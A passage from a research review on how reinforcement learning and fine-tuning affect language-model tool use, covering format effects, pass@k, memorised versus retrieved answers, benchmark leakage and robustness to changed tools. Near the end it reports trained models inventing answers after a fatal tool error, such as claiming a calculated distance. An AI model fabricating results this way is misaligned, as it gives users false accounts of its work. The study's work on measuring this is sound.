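Most of the improvement also appeared without the tool. The change in *G* made up 30% of the total movement for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL. These shares ignore the direction of the movement. *G* shrank for Qwen3-VL, which had been trained with the tool before its release, because the model improved faster without the tool than with it.

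They also ran the same RL with the tool removed. When tested without the tool, these models scored 0.644 and 0.678, and the models trained with it scored 0.636 and 0.681. So the tool-free improvement comes from practice on the questions, not practice with the tool. The result may well be different for a knowledge graph, because a medical graph can contain facts the model has never seen, whereas an image contains the answer whether or not the model zooms in. For the film-trained model, the matching control would be a copy trained on the same film questions without the graph and then tested on the medical questions. If that copy improved just as much, training with the four commands would explain none of the improvement.

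The last comparison, with a model trained on the target domain, helps show whether a low score reflects poor transfer or a hard task. In AlfWorld, the best model from another environment scored 31.5, while direct training reached 92, so the task was learnable and the transfer was poor. In SearchQA, direct training reached only 46, so small held-out gains there are weaker evidence that the other four models transferred poorly.

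### When the gain is only format

Automatic scoring usually looks for the answer in a fixed place. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) gives an example from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. When asked for a runner's average speed, a base model wrote "B) 5 m/s". The RL-trained model put the letter B inside a `\boxed{}` command, the usual way to mark a final answer in mathematics. Both answers were correct, but the scoring program checked only the box and marked the base model wrong. Over 500 questions, RL appeared to add 30.6 points. When the program accepted both formats, the gain was 9.8 points, so the other 20.8 points came from formatting.

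The same thing can happen when the prompts are identical and the training data comes from elsewhere. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements. They then tested it on ordinary mathematics:

| Test | Base model | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
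|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

The increase from 0.13 to 0.65 overstates how much skill transferred from disproving theorems to solving problems. Zouak and colleagues explain that the base model scored 0.13 largely because it did not follow the answer template, which it learned only during SFT. On GSM8K, where the base model already formatted its answers correctly, SFT added nothing and RL added 5 points, which is a more believable estimate of how much the model's mathematics improved.

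Another of their tests shows that a length limit can also make a base model look weaker than it is. The base model scored 0.36 when asked whether true theorems were true, but it called only 2.6% of them false. On 62%, it reached the limit while still reasoning and gave no verdict.

When a model uses tools, format covers its calls as well as its answer. A model that has learned to write one valid call per round will do better on any graph with the same commands, even if it is no better at choosing relations. This helps users, but it is a small part of tool-use skill. To measure how much of a gain comes from format, researchers can train a control model with a reward for well-formed transcripts and none for right answers. *Same Answer, New Box* cites earlier work in which a reward for format alone recovered most of the gain from RL on a single example. Without training another model, researchers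 can also report how often each model makes a faulty call or gives an unreadable answer.

### Did training teach the skill or bring it out?

Even if the film-trained model passes all these comparisons on medical questions, training might have taught it to search a graph, or the base model might already have been able to do so occasionally. A single score cannot distinguish the two, because an increase from 30% to 60% could mean that the model solves new questions or that it more consistently solves those the base model sometimes got right.

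Many researchers use pass@*k* to tell them apart. This is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a question succeeds. If a model makes *n* attempts and *c* of them are correct, the standard estimate is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With one correct answer in 64 attempts, pass@1 is 1.6%, pass@8 is 12.5% and pass@64 is 100%. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and a large *k* indicates which questions the model can solve at all.

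In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@*k* to argue that RL mostly brings out abilities the base model already has. In mathematics, programming and questions about images, RL-trained models were ahead at *k* = 1, but their base models overtook them as *k* grew. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at *k* = 128. They reason that if the base model can solve everything the trained model can, RL has only made good attempts more frequent, and has made the model abandon some approaches that occasionally worked.

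A model given many attempts may reach some correct answers by luck. Yue and colleagues checked the hardest GSM8K problems by hand and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 that the base model had solved. It is also nearly impossible for a program to pass a set of tests by luck. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) still saw lucky guesses as a problem. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, they counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and used another language model to judge the reasoning. By this measure, the RL-trained model scored higher than the base model at every *k* up to 1,024.

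Their explanation has a consequence for tool use. Let *p* be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that a sound attempt gives the right answer, β the same chance for an unsound one, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. With many attempts per question, the average weight that RL gives to a sound attempt is

(1 − *p*)(α − β) / σ.

A reward for the answer alone thus favours sound reasoning only to the extent that it succeeds more often than unsound reasoning. The same algebra holds if "sound" means that the model looked the answer up. RL will therefore favour lookups for obscure films, where memory usually fails, but the reward won't encourage them for famous films, where memory is as reliable as the graph and α equals β.

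A more basic weakness of pass@*k* is that what a model "can" solve always depends on the chosen *k*. A model that solves a question 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing 64 times in a row, so failure in *k* attempts does not prove inability. With unlimited attempts, even random text would eventually succeed, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, because almost any answer has some tiny probability.

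For tool use, the most direct test comes from Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*. They varied both the number of attempts and the number of search rounds allowed in each. Extra rounds can do what extra attempts cannot, because a chained question needs the first result before the model can write the second search. They trained a 7B model on 200 questions, once with SFT and once with RL, and gave it 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five rounds per attempt:

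| 100 test questions of each kind | Base model solved | After SFT | After RL | Gained by RL | Lost by RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Two chained searches | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

The base model was slightly ahead on the chained questions at *k* = 1 (36.3% against 33.5%), but the RL model led from about *k* = 4. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern, and Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL extended what the model could do.

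The numbers are too small to support that claim. If RL had made no difference, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. In the mathematics row, three questions were gained and three lost, which suggests how much turnover to expect when the totals do not change. The evidence that RL preserved more than SFT is stronger: nine chained questions were solvable only by the RL model and one only by the SFT model, a split that chance would produce about 2% of the time. Zhai and colleagues also found that the RL model gained nothing from search chains longer than those the base model used. In their account, RL shifted the model towards the existing strategies that worked more often.

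Other results from 2026 are consistent with this. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) tracked RL training on mathematics with a tool, sampling 16 answers to each problem. RL mainly increased the number of problems with almost all answers correct, while problems with no correct answer stayed hard. The weights in the first section imply this result, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. Ma and colleagues found that zooming in led to correct answers on more of the questions that their models had originally failed, but on hardly more of those that the trained model still failed without the tool.

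So far, there is good evidence that RL makes existing tool use more reliable, but only weak evidence that it creates abilities the base model lacked. These tests mostly used the kinds of questions the models had trained on. To learn how training on film questions affected performance on medical ones, a researcher would need to measure pass@*k* on the medical questions for both the trained model and the base model with the tool. If the base model caught up by *k* = 64, film training probably brought out an existing ability to search graphs, and very different training or a better prompt might have done the same. If the trained model stayed ahead on many questions and its calls supported its answers, there would be a much stronger case that training taught a new skill, though a user who gets only one attempt benefits either way.

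### Repeated runs and honest choices

Training results depend partly on chance, such as the order of the examples and the attempts the model happens to make. Fixing the seed, the starting number for the random choices, makes a run repeatable, and training with several seeds shows how much the results vary. Averaging eight attempts per task, as Xi and colleagues do, gives a steadier measurement of one trained model but doesn't show how results vary between training runs. They report no repeated training runs for the cells of their matrix, so differences of a few points are hard to interpret.

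Zouak and colleagues found that the gap between two versions of their reward varied widely across seeds. With their main seed, one version led by 11 points at classifying theorems as true or false. Over four seeds, its average lead was 4 points with a standard deviation of 15, and the order reversed in one seed, so they make no claim about the difference. They also compare models question by question, which removes variation due to question difficulty. SFT raised their main score from 0.30 to 0.35, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.03 to +0.12. For one version of RL, the gain was 0.20, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.27.

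Researchers also have to decide which checkpoint, or saved state of the model, to test. Choosing the one with the best held-out score can exaggerate transfer. If a run saved ten equally good checkpoints and their measured scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would still appear about 3 points better than average, almost as large a difference as the average held-out gain in the study by Xi and colleagues. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging over the last four checkpoints of each run and over three seeds. Choosing the checkpoint by its in-domain score alone is also sound.

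The same problem arises with any choice that researchers make after looking at held-out scores, including the prompt, the reward, the length of training and the number of tool rounds. If they try ten prompts on the medical graph and keep the best, they have adapted the system to medicine, even though they never trained the model on medical questions. Xi and colleagues largely used default settings, which limits this risk but may leave some models below their best.

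Researchers who need to tune for transfer can use a third group of domains. They might train on films, compare prompts and checkpoints on a sports graph, and run the medical test once, after fixing every setting.

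## How can one tell a found answer from a remembered one?

A model can learn medical facts in pretraining even if its tool training excludes medicine. The film-trained model has never queried a medical graph, but its base model's pretraining data almost certainly covered metformin and other drugs that treat type 2 diabetes. If the model names those other drugs correctly, it may have recalled them without any help from the four commands.

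The problem grows as models improve. MuSiQue, a set of chained questions from 2021, was meant to be unanswerable without the accompanying text. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model now scores over 26 F1 on those questions without the text. The model needn't have seen the questions before, since general knowledge of the world can be enough.

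Subtracting the base model's score only partly separates found answers from remembered ones. A fact that the model states both before and after training cancels out, but training can also change how readily the model states remembered facts. In *Search-on-Graph-R1*, the search tool lowered the untrained model's score by about 12 points, so that much of the later gain could be remembered answers that the tool had disrupted.

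Researchers have five main ways to separate the two sources. Applied to the question "Which drugs treat the same disease as metformin?", they look like this:

| Control | Change to the test | A model using memory | A model using the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book test | Remove the graph | Still names diabetes drugs | Cannot answer |
| Blocked evidence | Delete metformin's `treats` link | Still names diabetes drugs | Reports that the link is missing |
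| False return | Link metformin to migraine instead | Names diabetes drugs | Names migraine drugs |
| Invented facts | Give every drug and disease a made-up name | Guesses | Answers correctly |
| New facts | Ask about a drug approved last month | Guesses | Answers correctly |

Real models often fall between the last two columns. A model that learned in training what metformin treats might skip the first lookup and call `get_head_entities(treats, type 2 diabetes)`. The list of drugs then comes from the graph, but the disease used to find it came from memory.

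### Asking without the tool

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports closed-book scores for six recent models on four benchmarks for agents (models that search and use other tools over many steps). Each model got four attempts at each question, and a question counted as solved if any attempt was right. The models solved 38.9% on average across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of BrowseComp, whose 1,266 questions are supposed to require sustained browsing.

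Models that score similarly with tools can differ greatly in what they already know. With search, MiniMax M2.5 solved 73.0% of BrowseComp and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 69.8%. Without search, MiniMax solved 44.5% and DeepSeek solved 20.4%, so search added 28.5 points to MiniMax's score and 49.4 to DeepSeek's.

These differences do not show how many answers each model found by searching, because MiniMax may have looked up many facts it could also have recalled. When a model's closed-book score is high, a right answer could have come from either memory or search. When the score is near zero, the answers must come from somewhere else, although a model may recognise a name in its search results that it could not have produced unaided. The score also depends on the procedure, since four attempts give a model four chances to guess, and the researchers told the models to give their best guess when unsure.

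Checking whether the model called the tool is a poor way to tell a found answer from a remembered one. An agent may ignore a tool it has. In *From Crawled to Published* (2025), a web-search agent that could choose whether to search gave 17% of its answers from memory, without citing a page. An agent can also search for what it already knows. *Think Big, Search Small* (Cai, Zhao and Li, 2026) dropped 256 of 4,125 questions because its main agent had answered them without searching. On the remaining 3,869, a DeepSeek model with no retrieval still gave exactly the right answer 36.65% of the time, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash, working as a single agent with search, scored 37.24%. The table of no-retrieval scores lists the model only as "DeepSeek", but if it is the same model, search added less than one percentage point by this measure.

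### Taking the evidence away

A second control leaves the tool in place but removes the documents that support the answer. The *LiveBrowseComp* researchers used BrowseComp-Plus, a subset of BrowseComp with a fixed library of documents for each question. They deleted all the supporting documents from the search index and kept the irrelevant ones and the "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help. The models could search as usual but could not find support for the right answer. These are the percentages solved within four attempts:

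| Model | No tools | Search with evidence blocked |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 |
| Average | 26.1 | 6.2 |

Every model did worse with a useless search tool than with none. The researchers conclude that agents mainly use search to confirm their guesses, and go wrong when they find no confirmation. They call this "Intrinsic Knowledge Dependence".

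The experiment does not establish that explanation, because the two conditions differed in more than the blocked evidence. The remaining hard negatives could have misled the models into wrong answers. The closed-book prompt also encouraged guessing, while the default search prompt told models to cross-check sources and "avoid unsupported speculation". A model that followed both prompts would give its remembered answer in the closed-book condition and withhold it in the search condition.

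*MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that a failed tool can suppress a remembered answer even without misleading documents. The researchers gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model an error message in place of a tool result. On 162 questions that the model had answered correctly without a tool, it repeated its correct answer only 9% of the time when the error was an unavailable service and 35% of the time when it was a permission error.

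The fall also suggests that the agents did not simply answer from memory, whatever their searches returned. If they had, their blocked scores would have stayed close to their closed-book scores. Instead, they seldom gave a right answer that they could not support. To find out why, researchers could use the same prompt with an empty index, an index of irrelevant documents and an index with hard negatives, and count refusals separately from wrong answers.

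Memory may still have shaped the searches. *LiveBrowseComp* traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model examined, this was the model's own reasoning rather than a retrieved document in more than half of the queries, and the share passed 60% in later rounds. When a search returned supporting evidence, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

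The share of self-started queries is hard to interpret because a model can propose a candidate by inference as well as by recall, and proposing a candidate and then checking it is a reasonable way to search. A stricter sign of recall is a name that appears in neither the question nor any earlier result, such as "type 2 diabetes" in the shortened metformin search. Gu, Bhat and colleagues counted such names while agents tried to reach a target page by following links. GPT-5-mini mentioned an outside name in 48% of its steps when it could see only the links, and in 35% when it could also read the pages.

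### Giving the model a false result

If the tool returns a false result, the model's answer shows whether it followed the tool or its memory. Whether it *should* have followed the tool depends on which was right, so Varlamov and colleagues control for both. They first record the model's closed-book answer to each of 542 factual questions. They then present each question again with a tool call already made and a result they chose.

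Without a tool, a model correctly answered that Harry Morgan played Colonel Sherman T. Potter in the television series *M\*A\*S\*H*. When the tool returned McLean Stevenson, who played a different commanding officer in the series, the model changed its answer to Stevenson.

The main results cover four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters:

| | Tool result right | Tool result wrong |
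|---|---|---|
| **Memory right** | The sources agree, and the model should give their answer | The model should keep its own answer, and did so in 6.5–17.1% of cases |
| **Memory wrong** | The model should follow the tool, and did so in 86.0–93.1% of cases | The model should reject both and report the conflict, but repeated the tool's answer in 78.4–86.0% of cases |

These models rarely answer from memory once the tool has returned a definite value. Their right answers therefore probably came from the tool, but this isn't evidence of good judgement. A program that copied every result would do the same, even when its own answer was correct and the tool's was false. Two annotators read 120 responses in which a model had given the tool's false answer, and none of the responses mentioned a conflict between the tool and the model's memory.

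The size of the effect depends on the false values and how they are presented. Replacing nearly all the false values in an early version of the test made models repeat false results 15 to 22 points more often. Qwen2.5-7B repeated false values 35 points less often when they were presented as a retrieved passage instead of a tool's output. Larger models may also behave differently. In a single test, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model kept its correct answer in only 21% of cases. The study included no proprietary models.

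Training can change how much a model relies on its own answers over tool results without improving its judgement of which to trust. After SFT on examples of both kinds, Mistral-7B kept its correct answers 41.8 percentage points more often but followed correct tool results 27.6 points less often. Mistral-7B had mostly learned to distrust the tool, whereas the same training improved Gemma on both measures, by 17.0 and 5.6 points respectively.

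A model can answer a single lookup by copying one value, but in a chained lookup it must carry the altered fact into its next step. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) tests models by changing one link in a knowledge graph and asking two-step questions. Models often relied on what they had learned in training, or held so closely to the altered premise that they failed to use the real facts they also needed. *Counterfactual Benchmarking and Training for Factuality Consistency and Order-Robust Grounded Reasoning* (2026) extends the idea to chains that run through a table, a text passage and a piece of a knowledge graph, all with altered facts.

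For the film-trained model, an experimenter could alter the graph to link metformin to migraine and see whether the model next searches for migraine drugs. If it does, it is using the graph. If it doesn't, it may have ignored the result, or it may have rejected the link because it contradicts medical facts learned in training. Altered facts can therefore penalise a model for its medical knowledge. Invented names avoid this problem.

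### Inventing the facts

Gu, Bhat and colleagues built two versions of the same small world from 161,000 facts in Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. One version uses the real names. In the other, Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and Toronto becomes Metrovale, so the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. The links between the entities stay the same, and so does the reasoning that each question requires. The difference between the two scores,

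knowledge advantage = score with real names − score with invented names,

measures how much familiarity with the real names helps.

Without retrieval, the models scored an F1 of about 20 with real names and almost 0 with invented ones, so the renaming did remove the remembered answers. A single round of retrieval widened the gap between real and invented names by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini-2.0-Flash. Alternating between reasoning and retrieval narrowed it by 5.2 and 10.3 points respectively but did not eliminate it.

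Much of the remaining gap came from the search engine. When the researchers gave the models the right documents along with some distractors, the models did at least as well with invented names as with real ones. But the search engine, which relied on a language model to index the documents, found fewer of the right ones in the invented world. A researcher who tests only the invented version therefore can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak search engine, a hard question or a model that misses its usual background knowledge.

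Even with a matched pair, a lower score on the invented version doesn't prove that the model had been reciting answers. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) replaced the people, places, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia excerpts with fictitious ones. The models had the whole text and needed no tool. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers, all nine models did significantly worse on the fictitious versions, and the largest drop for any type of question was 15.7 points. If they had been reciting, they should have given the real-world answers to the fictitious questions, but they rarely did. Some models also lost points on questions whose answers the text stated outright. Unfamiliar names seem to make a text harder to work with, for reasons that simple recall doesn't explain.

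Renaming is easy in a knowledge graph, because a program can replace each entity's name wherever it occurs and leave the relation names unchanged. Private or very obscure records can serve the same purpose without renaming. Without searching, the model in *From Crawled to Published* could answer most questions from KILT, a collection of tasks based on Wikipedia, but not questions about the finances of very small companies. However, outside researchers cannot check results that rely on private records.

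### Asking about facts newer than the model

*LiveBrowseComp* asks about real facts that are too recent for the models to have learned. Each of its 335 questions, published in May 2026, has at least one clue that depends on something from the previous 90 days. The researchers drew events from six sources, covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sport and earthquakes. They removed widely reported events, which models can learn quickly through updates, and facts that might still change, such as a film's total earnings. Three people then tried each question, and the researchers dropped it if any of them solved it within 30 minutes.

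Every model solved less than 2% of these questions closed-book. With search, the eleven models solved between 28.0% and 43.2%, averaged over four attempts, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The researchers summarise the fall as roughly 25 to 40 points, but the individual falls in their results range from 13.8 to 35.8 points, with a mean of 28.6. Rankings also changed, with DeepSeek v3.2 placing last on BrowseComp but sixth on the new questions.

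The near-zero closed-book scores make this a strong test of search, because hardly any of the right answers can be pure recall. They don't prove that lost recall caused the whole drop in scores, since the new questions might also be harder. People who had not written any of the questions solved 31% of them and 30% of BrowseComp in similar amounts of time, which suggests that the two sets are about equally hard for people. But an obscure page from last month may be harder for an agent to find through its search service than for a person, and all the agents used the same service.

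If remembered answers had inflated the BrowseComp scores, the models that remembered the most answers should have dropped furthest. MiniMax M2.5 solved about twice as many BrowseComp questions closed-book as the other five models in the table above, but its drop of 32.4 points was within the range of theirs (23.1 to 34.1). Six models are too few to be sure, but memory of the answers is probably not the only cause of the drops.

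This kind of test also goes out of date, because the questions are public and a model trained after May 2026 may have learned both the events and the answers. Anyone who reuses the questions should first repeat the closed-book test with the new model.

### When the search finds the test itself

An agent with access to the open web can find an answer without remembering it or working it out, because the benchmark may be online. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three levels:

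| Level | What the agent retrieves | How the researchers detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | Web addresses that point to a benchmark or exam site | Matching addresses against known patterns |
| Question context | A page with the question's wording or source passage, but no answer | Measuring the longest stretch of text shared with the question |
| Explicit answer | A page with both the question and its answer | Asking another language model to judge the page |

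Researchers tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an openly available agent, on six sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent retrieved an explicit answer for about a quarter of the questions. In those cases, its provisional answer was right 19% of the time before it found the page containing the answer and 79% of the time in the next round. The two lower levels of exposure, in which the agent did not retrieve an explicit answer, had no consistent benefit. A web address that contains a benchmark's name does not reveal the answer, and on some of the sets the agent did worse on questions where such addresses turned up.

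Wang and colleagues report that contamination raised scores by up to 4%, but this may overstate the effect. The figure comes from 149 biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. It matches the difference between the agent's overall score (24.8%) and its score on questions with no contamination (20.8%). The agent found an explicit answer for only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most 2 points. The rest of the difference may exist only because the uncontaminated questions were harder. On MedMCQA, the same comparison would suggest that contamination *lowered* the score. For a rough estimate, we can assume that without the leaked answers, the agent would have done as well on those questions as on the ones where it saw only metadata. Leaked answers then added about 2.5 points to its MedMCQA score.

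An agent can also find a leaked answer without benefiting from it. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with the question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams, and scored 99%. With search turned off, it scored 97%, so the leak could hardly have helped. The test is unsuitable for measuring search both because many of its answers are leaked online and because the model could answer nearly all the questions without searching.

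Restricting the agent to a curated source does not always prevent it from finding leaked answers. Valyu, a commercial agent that appears to search restricted sources such as the medical archive PubMed, found no leaked answers to the MedQA questions. But on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, its leakage rate was 78%. A local copy of a medical graph avoids the problem, as long as the model cannot reach the internet some other way, such as through a code interpreter.

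### Removing questions that models can already answer

Researchers can also leave the facts unchanged and discard the questions that models answer closed-book. Arya (2026) did this in *RECON* for 1,604 questions about long criminal, medical and financial case files. Three models tried every question without the files and could decline to answer. Arya removed the 190 questions that at least two models got right, leaving 1,414.

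The cases are invented, so no model could have remembered them. The 190 questions must have been guessable, perhaps because the wording or the answer options gave something away. Models may also have answered some of them correctly by luck. On a question with six options and one right answer, at least two of three models guessing at random would be right 7.4% of the time. Questions about invented facts therefore need a closed-book test too.

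Filtering can also bias a comparison between models. Suppose models A and B each know 20 of 100 questions from memory and can find the answers to half of the others with a tool. Both score 60%. If the filter removes the 20 questions that A knows, A can't answer any of the remaining 80 from memory and scores 50%. If what B knows is unrelated to what A knows, B still remembers 16 of the 80 and finds half of the other 64, so it scores 60%. The filter has given B a 10-point lead, even though both models are equally good at finding answers. Arya's rule has this weakness because the benchmark also ranks all three filtering models, but the effect is milder because it takes two models to remove a question.

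Filtering also changes the mix of questions. Of the 256 questions that Cai and colleagues dropped, 182 came from PopQA, one of their five sources. Closed-book filters tend to remove simple questions and questions about famous entities, so the remaining set may understate how well a system works on the questions people usually ask.

These biases matter less if researchers keep every question and report results separately for those the base model could answer closed-book and those it could not. To measure the effect of film training on medical questions, they would sort the questions once, using several closed-book attempts by the base model. They would then give both the base and trained models the graph and compare them on the questions the base model could not answer closed-book. Training can also change what a model recalls, so researchers also need to test the trained model closed-book.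 Varlamov and colleagues handle this by comparing models before and after training only on questions that both answered correctly closed-book or both answered incorrectly.

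## Does the model read the tool's description or rely on familiar names?

Giving every entity in a graph a made-up name prevents a model from remembering the answers, but the tool stays the same as in training. On a graph of invented films, the film-trained model could still reproduce from memory the command names, argument format and order of calls it practised in training.

To detect this, researchers keep the questions and change one feature of the tool at a time. The prompt describes the tool as it now is, so a model that reads the description has what it needs. For the film-trained model, the main tests would look like this:

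| Test | Change | What a reciting model does |
|---|---|---|
| Random name | `get_tail_entities` becomes `tool_c3d8`, with the same description | Calls `get_tail_entities` |
| Contrary description | `get_tail_entities` stays, but its description says it returns only test data, and a new command does its old job | Calls it anyway |
| Changed rule | The graph returns ratings out of 100 instead of 10 | Reports a rating of 78 out of 10 |
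| Shortcut | A new command finds all films by the same director in one call | Makes the usual three calls |
| Reversed order | `get_tail_entities` must now run before `get_tail_relations` | Lists the relations first |
| New domain, same structure | Drugs and diseases replace directors and films | Asks for `directed_by` |

### Twelve tools and a city of random names

Lv and colleagues ran all six tests in their study of OpenAgent, presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. OpenAgent is their name for tool use in conditions that change after training. Their twelve tools look up places in Beijing. One turns a place's name into coordinates, another turns coordinates into a telephone number, and others return districts, distances or ticket prices. The researchers replaced the real place names and telephone numbers with random strings, and the training and test databases had no places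 in common, so a model could hardly remember a telephone number, though it might guess a district.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 6,050 questions, once with SFT and once with RL, and tested it on 880 others. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the end of training. Where they altered two or three tools in separate runs, it gives the average across those runs.

| Test | Untrained | SFT | RL |
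|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Random tool name | 22.4 | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| Familiar name, contrary description | 20.8 | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| Changed rule | 29.2 | 72.7 | 92.4 |
| Shortcut tool | 28.7 | 81.0 | 90.2 |
| Reversed order | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| Medical domain, same structure | 26.8 | 59.2 | 87.8 |
| Error message naming a replacement tool | 23.1 | 57.3 | 89.1 |
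| Empty result, other tools available | 19.8 | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| Question padded with irrelevant text | 14.0 | 75.2 | 61.0 |

The untrained model also lost points on most of the tests, so habits from training don't explain all of a trained model's loss. With random names, the untrained model scored 7 points lower, although it had never practised the original ones, because meaningful names help even without training. The share of the training gain that survives each change is therefore a fairer measure. With random names, the SFT model kept about four-fifths of its gain and the RL model kept all of it. In the medical domain, the SFT model kept 61% and the RL model kept 98%.

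These averages understate how often the model fails on questions that need the renamed tool, because each random-name run renamed only one tool and many of the 880 questions don't need it.

### What the scores leave out

The contrary-description test shows why it helps to count calls as well as right answers. In one run, the tool for finding adult ticket prices kept its name but was given the description of a tool that only calculates service fees. The untrained model called it at a rate of only 1.6%, compared with 23.4% for the SFT model, so SFT had taught the model to rely on the name.

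The RL model's losses have a different cause. In another run, the coordinate tool was described as always returning the location of the Eiffel Tower. The RL model almost never called it (0.1%) but still scored only 73.5. When the researchers removed the old tool and offered only its newly named replacement, the same model scored 91.7. The model acted on the description and could use the new tool, but it often failed to switch to it when both were listed. The score alone could wrongly suggest that the model had followed the familiar name.

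In the changed-rule test, the ticket tools returned a discounted price and the model had to work out the original. The discount factor for adults changed from 0.5 to 0.1. In one transcript, the SFT model cites the new factor correctly but then gives 18.8 / 0.1 as 94.0 instead of 188. Dividing by 0.2, the old factor for child tickets, would give 94.0. The RL model's score did not drop on this test.

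Adding a shortcut tool barely affects accuracy because the model can still reach the answer without it, so a more useful measure is how often the model uses the shortcut. For a tool that finds a place's name from its coordinates in one step, the rate was 27.7% for the untrained model, 6.5% after RL and 1.0% after SFT. The RL model used one of the other two shortcuts slightly more often than the untrained model did, but the SFT model almost never used any of the three.

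Surrounding the request with a chatty message reversed the ranking. The RL model lost 30 points, and the SFT model lost 7. Whatever RL taught the model about reading tool descriptions did not carry over to reading long questions.

### Reversed order defeated both versions

In training, the tools converted a name to coordinates, coordinates to a telephone number, and a telephone number back to a name. The reversed version ran this cycle backwards, so finding the coordinates of a named place took two calls instead of one. Both trained models lost more than half of their original score and kept only about 37% of what training had added. The RL model also made 1.8 calls per question instead of 2.7, which is consistent with it stopping at the point where the route it learned in training would have ended.

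At least one reversed tool in this test also had a new name (`caller_id_lookup` became `search_tel_by_name`), so the test doesn't quite isolate a single change. But renaming alone lowered the RL model's score very little, so it cannot explain a loss of 48 points.

The SFT result depends heavily on when the researchers stopped training. After 200, 400 and 600 steps, the SFT model scored 16.9, 13.4 and 15.1 on reversed order, below the untrained model's 20.2. By step 800 its score had jumped to 39.7. Its ordinary test score rose by less than a point between steps 600 and 800, so a developer could not have used that score to tell the two models apart. The researchers trained only one model per method, so it is unclear whether the jump would recur.

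### Invented answers after fatal errors

Lv and colleagues also made a necessary tool fail with no substitute available. The right response is to say that the answer cannot be found, which the untrained model did 12.2% of the time and the SFT model 0.2%. After the message "The tool is not available", the SFT model wrote that it had calculated the distance and gave 10343.2 metres. The RL model detected the failure and sometimes refused, but in other cases it proposed to "assume the distance is approximately 10000 meters" and submitted that figure as its answer.

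The researchers attribute the RL model's behaviour to its reward, which gave 0.8 for a correct answer and 0.2 for correct format. Because all the questions in training had answers, a guess could earn more than a refusal. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the reward.

To check whether the simulated tools had caused these patterns, they replaced the distance tool with a live driving-distance service and retrained both models on its results. They saw the same trends, including the near-zero refusal rate after SFT.

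### Training on disturbances

The remedy that Lv and colleagues propose for SFT is to put disturbances into the training transcripts. By default, 30% of the training data is disturbed, in three ways:

- Feedback: a tool returns something unexpected, and the transcript shows the model correcting its call.
- Solvability: a tool fails for good, and the transcript ends in a refusal.
- Symbols: another model rewrites tool names and descriptions.

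They tested the result on one difficult task of each type. The first three columns give the change in score as a percentage of the score with nothing altered, so −50.4% means the score fell by about half.

| After 800 steps | Contrary description | Error naming a replacement | "Reversed order" | Refusals after a fatal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | −50.4% | −45.3% | −28.0% | 0.2% |
| All three disturbances | −4.1% | −5.3% | −9.8% | 99.6% |
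| Feedback only | −30.1% | −3.2% | −27.0% | 1.7% |
| Solvability only | −38.9% | −36.5% | −31.7% | 99.2% |
| Symbols only | −14.9% | −34.2% | −10.6% | 2.1% |

The amount of disturbed data mattered less than the mix. With 20% disturbed data instead of 30%, refusals fell to 90.4% and the other losses grew by 2 to 6 points. With 40%, the results were also slightly worse than with 30%.

The third column is labeled as reversed order but probably shows the medical results. In the study's detailed results, plain SFT lost 51.8% on reversed order and 28.0% in the medical domain. The column's figures for the untrained model and for plain SFT at all four checkpoints match the medical ones to the decimal. Rewritten names would also plausibly help in a domain where every tool has a new name. If the remaining rows are medical results too, the remedy's effect on reversed order is unknown. The second column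 doesn't match the detailed results for its test either, so its exact values are doubtful.

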